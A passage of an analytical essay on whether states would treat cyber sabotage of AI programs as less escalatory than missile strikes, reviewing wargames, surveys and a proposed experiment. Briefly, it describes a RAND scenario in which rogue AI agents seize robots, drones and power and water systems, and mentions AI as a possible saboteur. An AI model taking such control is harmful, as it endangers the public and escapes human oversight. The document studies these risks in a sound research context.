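Booth and Reddie acknowledge doubts about external validity, but answer that for questions like this "the alternative to wargaming data is no data at all." That is a good reason to run the games, but not to believe that their results will hold in a real crisis. For escalation, unlike deterrence, there are some real-world data to compare the results with.

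### Why the record of real incidents is a weak check

Valeriano, Maness and Jensen found no link to escalation in their collection of cyber incidents from 2000 to 2014, and Healey and Jervis knew of no armed reply to a cyber attack when they wrote in 2020. The two standard older datasets that Letchford and colleagues describe are of little help because most of the history they cover predates computer networks. One covers 482 crises since 1918, and the other covers military disputes since 1816.

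This record is what the firebreak view predicts. It is also what we would expect to see if there were no firebreak and governments simply avoided launching cyber attacks that might start a war. Suppose that governments consider 100 cyber attacks. All the figures are invented:

| Type of cyber attack | Considered | Launched | Chance of an armed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 80 | 76 | 1% |
| Deadly | 20 | 1 | 50% |

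Among the 77 attacks that governments launch, we would expect about one armed reply, or less than 2 percent. If they had launched all 100, we would expect about eleven. Suppose a missile strike that killed as many people would also have a 50 percent chance of drawing an armed reply. The choice of weapon would then make no difference, but a scholar who looked only at the record would see dozens of cyber attacks and almost no retaliation.

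Selection has the opposite effect on the record of missile strikes, making them look more escalatory than they are. Governments tend to fire missiles when they have already accepted the risk of a war, or are fighting one, so missile strikes often draw armed retaliation for reasons that have little to do with the weapon. Both distortions would therefore exaggerate the firebreak in a comparison of the records of cyber attacks and missile strikes.

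A matched pair of incidents would be better evidence, and Lin-Greenberg found one for drones. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched airstrikes on rebels and supply convoys that Turkey backed. The countries and the war were the same, so the difference is hard to attribute to selection, although Russia may also have been angrier the second time. In response to the general worry about selection, Lin-Greenberg argues that states fly drones in high-stakes places, such as the South China Sea, and that no state fully controls whether a crisis escalates. Both points apply to hacking too. But there is no similar pair for cyber attacks, in which one country hit another with malware and then did the same damage with a bomb.

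Tantalus solves part of the selection problem because it records attacks that players planned and then dropped. But if fear of the consequences keeps a player from planning an attack at all, Tantalus can't record it. Even a game with perfect records therefore misses some of the caution that may be preventing escalation in the real world.

The record still shows that ordinary hacking does not often lead to war, since we would know by now if it did. But we can't use it to predict how a government would respond to the deadly attacks in the bottom row of the table, which are the ones the firebreak experiments describe.

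### Language models as players

Language models can stand in for human experts in wargames only if they behave like people, and *Human vs. Machine* (2024) gives reasons for doubt. Models are appealing because experts are scarce and busy, whereas a researcher could run ten thousand games with models over a weekend and vary any detail of the scenario. The study had models simulate teams in a two-move wargame that human experts had also played. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the differences depended on which model was used.

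The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers told them to act out a discussion among the players or just state what the team would do. In these discussions, the simulated players hardly engaged with one another. The models also couldn't reproduce the influence of players' backgrounds and personal preferences. That rules out one of their most attractive uses, predicting how the answers of generals, diplomats and voters would differ.

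These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the much more capable ones that have since replaced them may imitate experts more closely. But to serve as evidence about the firebreak, a model's choices would have to change by the same amount as human choices do when malware replaces the missile. A model could match humans on 20 of 21 actions and still get that difference wrong. It might also get the difference right only because its training data included the published experiments, in which case the match wouldn't independently confirm Kreps and Schneider's result.

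Running more games wouldn't help much, because every copy of a model shares the same quirks. If we treat a thousand runs of one model as a team of a thousand, again with r at 0.3, the design effect is about 301, so the runs provide roughly as much information as three independent players. Models are probably more useful for testing a game before people play it, such as checking whether a scenario is confusing or whether everyone picks the first option on the list.

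## Whether the findings would hold for attacks on AI programs

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage each other's AI programs. An AI program is a state's or company's effort to build the most capable AI systems, including its staff, software, trained models and data centers. The three writers argue that a state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate the others or lose control of what it had built, so its rivals would rather disable its program than let it succeed. They expect the rivals to start with covert cyber attacks and perhaps eventually bomb data centers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it.

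The standoff could keep the peace only if states tolerated some sabotage. If a government responded to the hacking of a data center with missiles, the first successful attack could start a war. A firebreak between cyber and kinetic attacks would make hacking safer, but a state whose hacking failed would then have to consider a kinetic attack, which would be much more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists whether such sabotage would prompt further escalation as an open question.

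No published experiment appears to have tested attacks on AI programs, so any answer has to draw on studies of other targets. Those studies suggest that a state would probably not use force over a first, quiet hack of its AI program. They are a much poorer guide to what it would do after a tenth hack, or after one that made it lose its lead.

### Exercises about AI crises

Two small surveys come close to the subject, but they asked people whether to attack an AI program, not how to respond to an attack on one. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI risk, to estimate the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first read a crisis story in which they were the US president and learned that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself,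 and that China would put it in charge of the country's systems, including its military, within days or weeks. Their security team unanimously recommended an immediate military strike. Of those who read the story, 38 percent authorized the strike, which would be 8 people out of 21.

The forum post *mikko's shortform* reports a similar experiment on about 40 Americans. Ninety percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorized a preemptive strike on China. The groups were small, but a 70-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance even if only ten conservatives and ten liberals had read the story.

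Some people would apparently authorize bombing a country over an AI program that had not yet hurt anyone. But the LessWrong story described a plausible threat to the nation's existence, and readers could only choose whether to approve the strike. They had no option to sabotage the Chinese system by hacking it, which some might have preferred.

RAND has run longer exercises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the US president. Participants first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government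 support.

Participants' views on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. The scenario didn't include an attack on either country's AI program.

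RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes a global cyber attack by rogue AI agents. According to the full report, the AI takes control of robots, drones and the systems that run power and water supplies. In four runs, participants' responses depended on who they thought was responsible. That fits the research on attribution, but AI was the attacker in this scenario rather than the target.

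The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, came closer to the right method with the 2023 experimental wargames described in *Algorithmic Stability*. They varied how much experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's military AI, but didn't include an attack on an AI developer. Neither did CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise in which members of Congress from both parties played the US government. Their opponent, an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, targeted ports and logistics.

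In another game, Intelligence Rising, players run states and companies that are racing to build AGI. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team tried to slow China's program by blocking all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This is an example of escalation after an attempt to hold back an AI program, but the attempt was economic, and the higher odds reflected the moderator's judgment rather than a decision by the Chinese team.

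*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a game based on that scenario. A dozen people took part, and a roll of the dice decided what values the AI started with. Two sessions of such a game can turn out differently because of the dice, the players or the facilitator, so comparing one session in which a data center is hacked with another in which it is bombed would reveal little about the effect of the weapon.

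None of these exercises compares a cyber attack on an AI program with a physical attack that does the same harm.

### Why a first hack might not lead to force

Corrupting a training run kills nobody, so it may provoke less support for retaliation. In Kreps and Das's experiment, deaths raised support for airstrikes by about 32 points. But their non-lethal attack was a theft from bank accounts, which hardly changes the balance of power between two states, as an attack on an AI program might. Leal and Musgrave's respondents also thought billions of dollars in damage deserved the same retaliation as several deaths, and the largest data centers cost billions. The absence of deaths is therefore a better reason to expect restraint when hackers waste a few weeks of computing than when they wreck a data center.

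In a real crisis, a missile aimed at a data center could also kill some of the people who work there, so even a government that cared only about the harm might respond more mildly to hacking than to bombing.

Some sabotage would also be hard to see. Hackers could tamper with a model's training data so that the model performs badly, without causing physical damage. The experts in Lin-Greenberg's survey ranked visible military actions as more escalatory, which suggests that quiet sabotage would rank low. However, they weren't deciding how to respond to an attack on their own country.

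Sabotage of an AI program may be even harder to detect than other cyber attacks, because developers' experiments often fail for ordinary reasons. A government can't retaliate for an attack that its engineers have mistaken for a bug. An attack on the cooling system or the power supply would be harder to miss, because everyone at the site would notice if the data center stopped working.

The victim may discover the sabotage and still not know who was responsible. But in Jardine, Porter and Shandler's experiment, doubt held Americans back less when the suspect was a rival. Very few states have both the skill and the motive to sabotage a leading AI program, and if two countries are racing each other, each will suspect the other immediately.

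Serious harm can also make people act before they are sure. In the tabletop game about Russia that The Republic of Agora describes, one security firm was highly confident that the Russian government was responsible, another blamed politically motivated hackers, and the US National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Some participants were still willing to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating, because the attack was so severe. The game doesn't show how severe an attack must be for people to act despite their doubts.

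After an attack on an AI program, investigators might have to consider the AI itself as a suspect, as in RAND's robot scenario, along with foreign hackers, a disloyal employee and a technical fault. This could give a crisis time to cool. It would also let the attacker plausibly deny responsibility, although Pischedda and Cheon's experiment on an explosion in Poland found no clear sign that a denial reduces support for force.

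### Why an AI program might be different

The evidence for expecting less restraint is weaker and comes mostly from small-group discussions, formal models and reasoning from history. But the reasons concern how AI programs differ from ordinary targets such as banks and power stations, so experiments on ordinary targets can't rule them out.

Leaders may respond differently to an attack on an AI program because they may think the program will decide which country is more powerful. Most Americans see U.S. leadership in AI as crucial, according to a nationally representative survey of 2,000 people reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. But people who think their country must lead in AI may not be willing to fight over a data center. The Two Moonshots exercise provides slightly more direct evidence, since participants who expected a lasting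 advantage from AGI wanted more aggressive action. However, they were responding to a rival's progress, not to an attack.

The closest experiment is the nuclear crisis game that Schneider and colleagues ran, in which the target was similarly important. Its results seem to point away from escalation, because teams with vulnerable nuclear command systems mostly became more careful. But they held back partly because they doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. Sabotage of an AI program would leave the victim's aircraft and missiles in working order, so the victim wouldn't have this reason for caution. The game is probably a better guide to how attackers would behave. Most teams with a way into the enemy's nuclear command system used it once the enemy had invaded, and a state with access to a rival's AI program might be similarly tempted. Still, those teams were already at war, while the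 sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect would begin in peacetime.

A deadline could also make force more attractive. Predd and colleagues report that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. The LessWrong survey also included a deadline of days or weeks, but it had no version without one, so the deadline's contribution to the 38 percent is unknown.

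A deadline would change the purpose of retaliation for the victim of sabotage. A government that wants to punish an attacker can take months and settle on sanctions, but one that expects the attacker to pull ahead permanently within eight weeks needs to slow the attacker down before then. Hacking back would be the obvious choice, and the West Point cadets' preference for responding in kind suggests that many officers would favor it. But if the attacker has disconnected its most important data centers from outside networks, bombing them may be the only quick option left. The victim could then cross the firebreak for practical reasons, even if it regarded hacking as much less serious than bombing. No cyber experiment appears to have given victims such a deadline.

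Sabotage might also become routine. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did. These payoffs are invented, with the American payoff first in each pair:

| | China doesn't sabotage | China sabotages |
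|---|---|---|
| US doesn't sabotage | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| US sabotages | 12, 1 | 4, 4 |

The United States does better by sabotaging whatever China does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if China doesn't sabotage, and 4 instead of 1 if China does. The same is true for China, so both sabotage and get 4, although each would have got 10 if neither had. Mutual sabotage is also the equilibrium in Root's one-shot version, even though cooperation produces the most economic growth.

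This model addresses why states would attack, and it treats sabotage by malware and sabotage by missiles as the same policy. It can't show how officials would feel after several attacks. Healey and Jervis expect frequent crises to make states less tolerant of hacking, while Booth and Reddie suspect that the players in their game had resigned themselves to it. Neither pair tested its idea by randomly varying the number of attacks.

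Repeated delays could matter more than repeated thefts because they add up. Four hacks that each delayed a program by three months would set it back a year, as long as China's entire moonshot was due to take in RAND's scenario. Even if no single hack seemed to justify force, a government that looked at the total delay might decide after the fourth that it was about to lose the race.

The last reason is that spying on an AI program can look like preparation for an attack. Buchanan and Cunningham described this danger for military and other important networks. In CSIS's exercise, leaders were unsure whether the Chinese intrusions were a signal or preparation for war. Intruders in port and logistics networks are more alarming than intruders in an AI company, though, because an army needs ports and logistics to move troops and supplies.

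However, states that rely on the threat of sabotage would have to spy on each other's AI programs constantly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the threat keeps the situation stable only if each side can see the other's progress. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for a rival state to get in. Each government would therefore expect to find foreign hackers in its AI companies from time to time.

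Hackers discovered inside an AI program might be measuring its progress, stealing the model or preparing to destroy it. If such discoveries became common, officials might learn to stay calm about them, as they have with ordinary espionage. That might be harder if they found the hackers a week before an important model was due to finish training.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could run an experiment that combines two kinds of attack with two kinds of target. Officials would read that a rival state had used either malware or a missile to attack a site in their country. The site would be either a data center where a company was training the country's most advanced AI system or a car factory of the same value. In all four versions, the attack would destroy machinery, kill nobody and stop work for six months, and the intelligence agencies would be certain who did it. The officials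 would choose from the same list of responses, ranging from doing nothing to an air strike.

The main question is whether the gap between malware and missiles changes with the target. These figures are invented:

| Support for air strikes | Missile | Malware | Effect of the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car factory | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| AI program, if the firebreak holds | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
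| AI program, if the firebreak fails | 60% | 60% | 0 |

In the middle row, a hacked AI program creates more support for air strikes than a bombed car factory does, yet the firebreak is as strong as before. Researchers who asked only about hacking would see support rise from 30 to 50 percent and might wrongly conclude that the firebreak had gone. Similarly, the reasons for expecting escalation, such as a decisive target or a deadline, could make officials more willing to use force after any attack without making them treat hacking and bombing alike.

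Respondents might also add details to the story. Those who read that hackers got into the data center may assume that the hackers stole the AI model before wrecking the machines. This suspicion would raise support for force mainly in the version with malware and an AI program, because a missile strike involves no theft and a car factory has no AI model worth stealing. The firebreak would then look weaker than it is. The story should therefore state that the hackers took nothing, and the researchers should ask respondents afterward whether they believed it. They should also ask how long respondents expected the delay to last, because some may assume that the company kept a copy of its work elsewhere.

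The experiment would cover only destructive attacks, because a missile strike can't reproduce the subtlest sabotage, such as slightly degrading a training run. Researchers could also add a version in which a chip embargo delays the AI program by six months. If officials reacted as strongly to the embargo as to the malware, the delay would seem to matter more to them than the hacking.

A more ambitious version could randomly assign officials to read about one, two or four hacks, to test whether they lose patience as attacks accumulate. Some would read about a single hack that caused a year's delay and others about four hacks that each caused three months' delay, to separate the effect of the number of attacks from that of the total harm.

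### How many officials it would take

Suppose first that researchers only want to know whether malware and a missile produce different levels of support when the target is a data center. To detect a difference of d between two groups, they need roughly this many people in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

p is the expected level of support. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent cutoff for a difference in either direction, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. With 40 percent support and a 10-point difference, the calculation is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.01, or about 376 people per group and 752 in total. (The formula uses 40 percent for both groups. The exact number is about 20 lower if support falls to 30 percent in the second group and about 10 higher if it rises to 50 percent.)

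Testing whether the gap changes with the target takes many more people. The researchers now have to subtract one gap from another, and each gap has its own random error. If N people take part in total, the variance, which measures the size of the random error, is:

- for one gap between two groups of N/2 people, 4p(1 − p)/N
- for the difference between two gaps, with four groups of N/4 people, 16p(1 − p)/N

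The second variance is four times the first, so the researchers need four times as many people for the same precision. To detect a 10-point change in the gap, such as the drop from 10 points to zero in the invented table, they would need about 3,008 people, or 752 in each of the four groups. To detect a drop from 10 points to 5, they would need about 12,000.

A team that split 752 people among all four versions would have a good chance of detecting the weapon's average effect. But if the firebreak disappeared for attacks on AI programs, the team would have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the change. Finding no significant change would therefore be almost no evidence that the firebreak had held.

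These numbers are easy to reach with an online survey of the public but very hard with officials. Girven reports that RAND's AGI series had reached 52 two-hour exercises and more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 700 places, and some people may have filled more than one. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports only 119 participants across ten exercises on another scenario.

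Senior officials outside the United States take part in such exercises, but in small numbers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France with 15 to 20 senior officials each in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. At that rate, recruiting 3,008 officials would take about 150 to 200 sessions. The officials would also have to answer privately before any discussion to keep their answers independent.

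Researchers could use fewer officials by having each one respond to all four versions. Some officials favor force more than others, but that difference largely cancels out when each person's answers are compared with one another. If the correlation between a person's answers to any two versions is c, detecting the 10-point change takes about 752 × (1 − c) officials. With a correlation of 0.5, which is a guess, 376 would be enough.

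But officials who see all four versions will realize what the researchers are testing. Someone who has just recommended an air strike in response to a missile may recommend one in response to malware too, to be consistent. Researchers could check for this by varying the order of the versions and comparing officials' first answers with their later ones. They could also test members of the public, showing some all four versions and others only one. If the gap were much smaller in the first group, the officials' results would probably understate the firebreak too.

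Spreading 376 officials over four countries would give 94 from each. That is enough for an overall estimate if the countries are similar, but not for finding out whether they differ. Comparing two countries would mean subtracting one change in the gap from another, which would again require about four times as many people. The choice of countries would therefore matter a great deal. European officials are relatively easy to recruit, but the American and Chinese governments are the most likely to face this decision.
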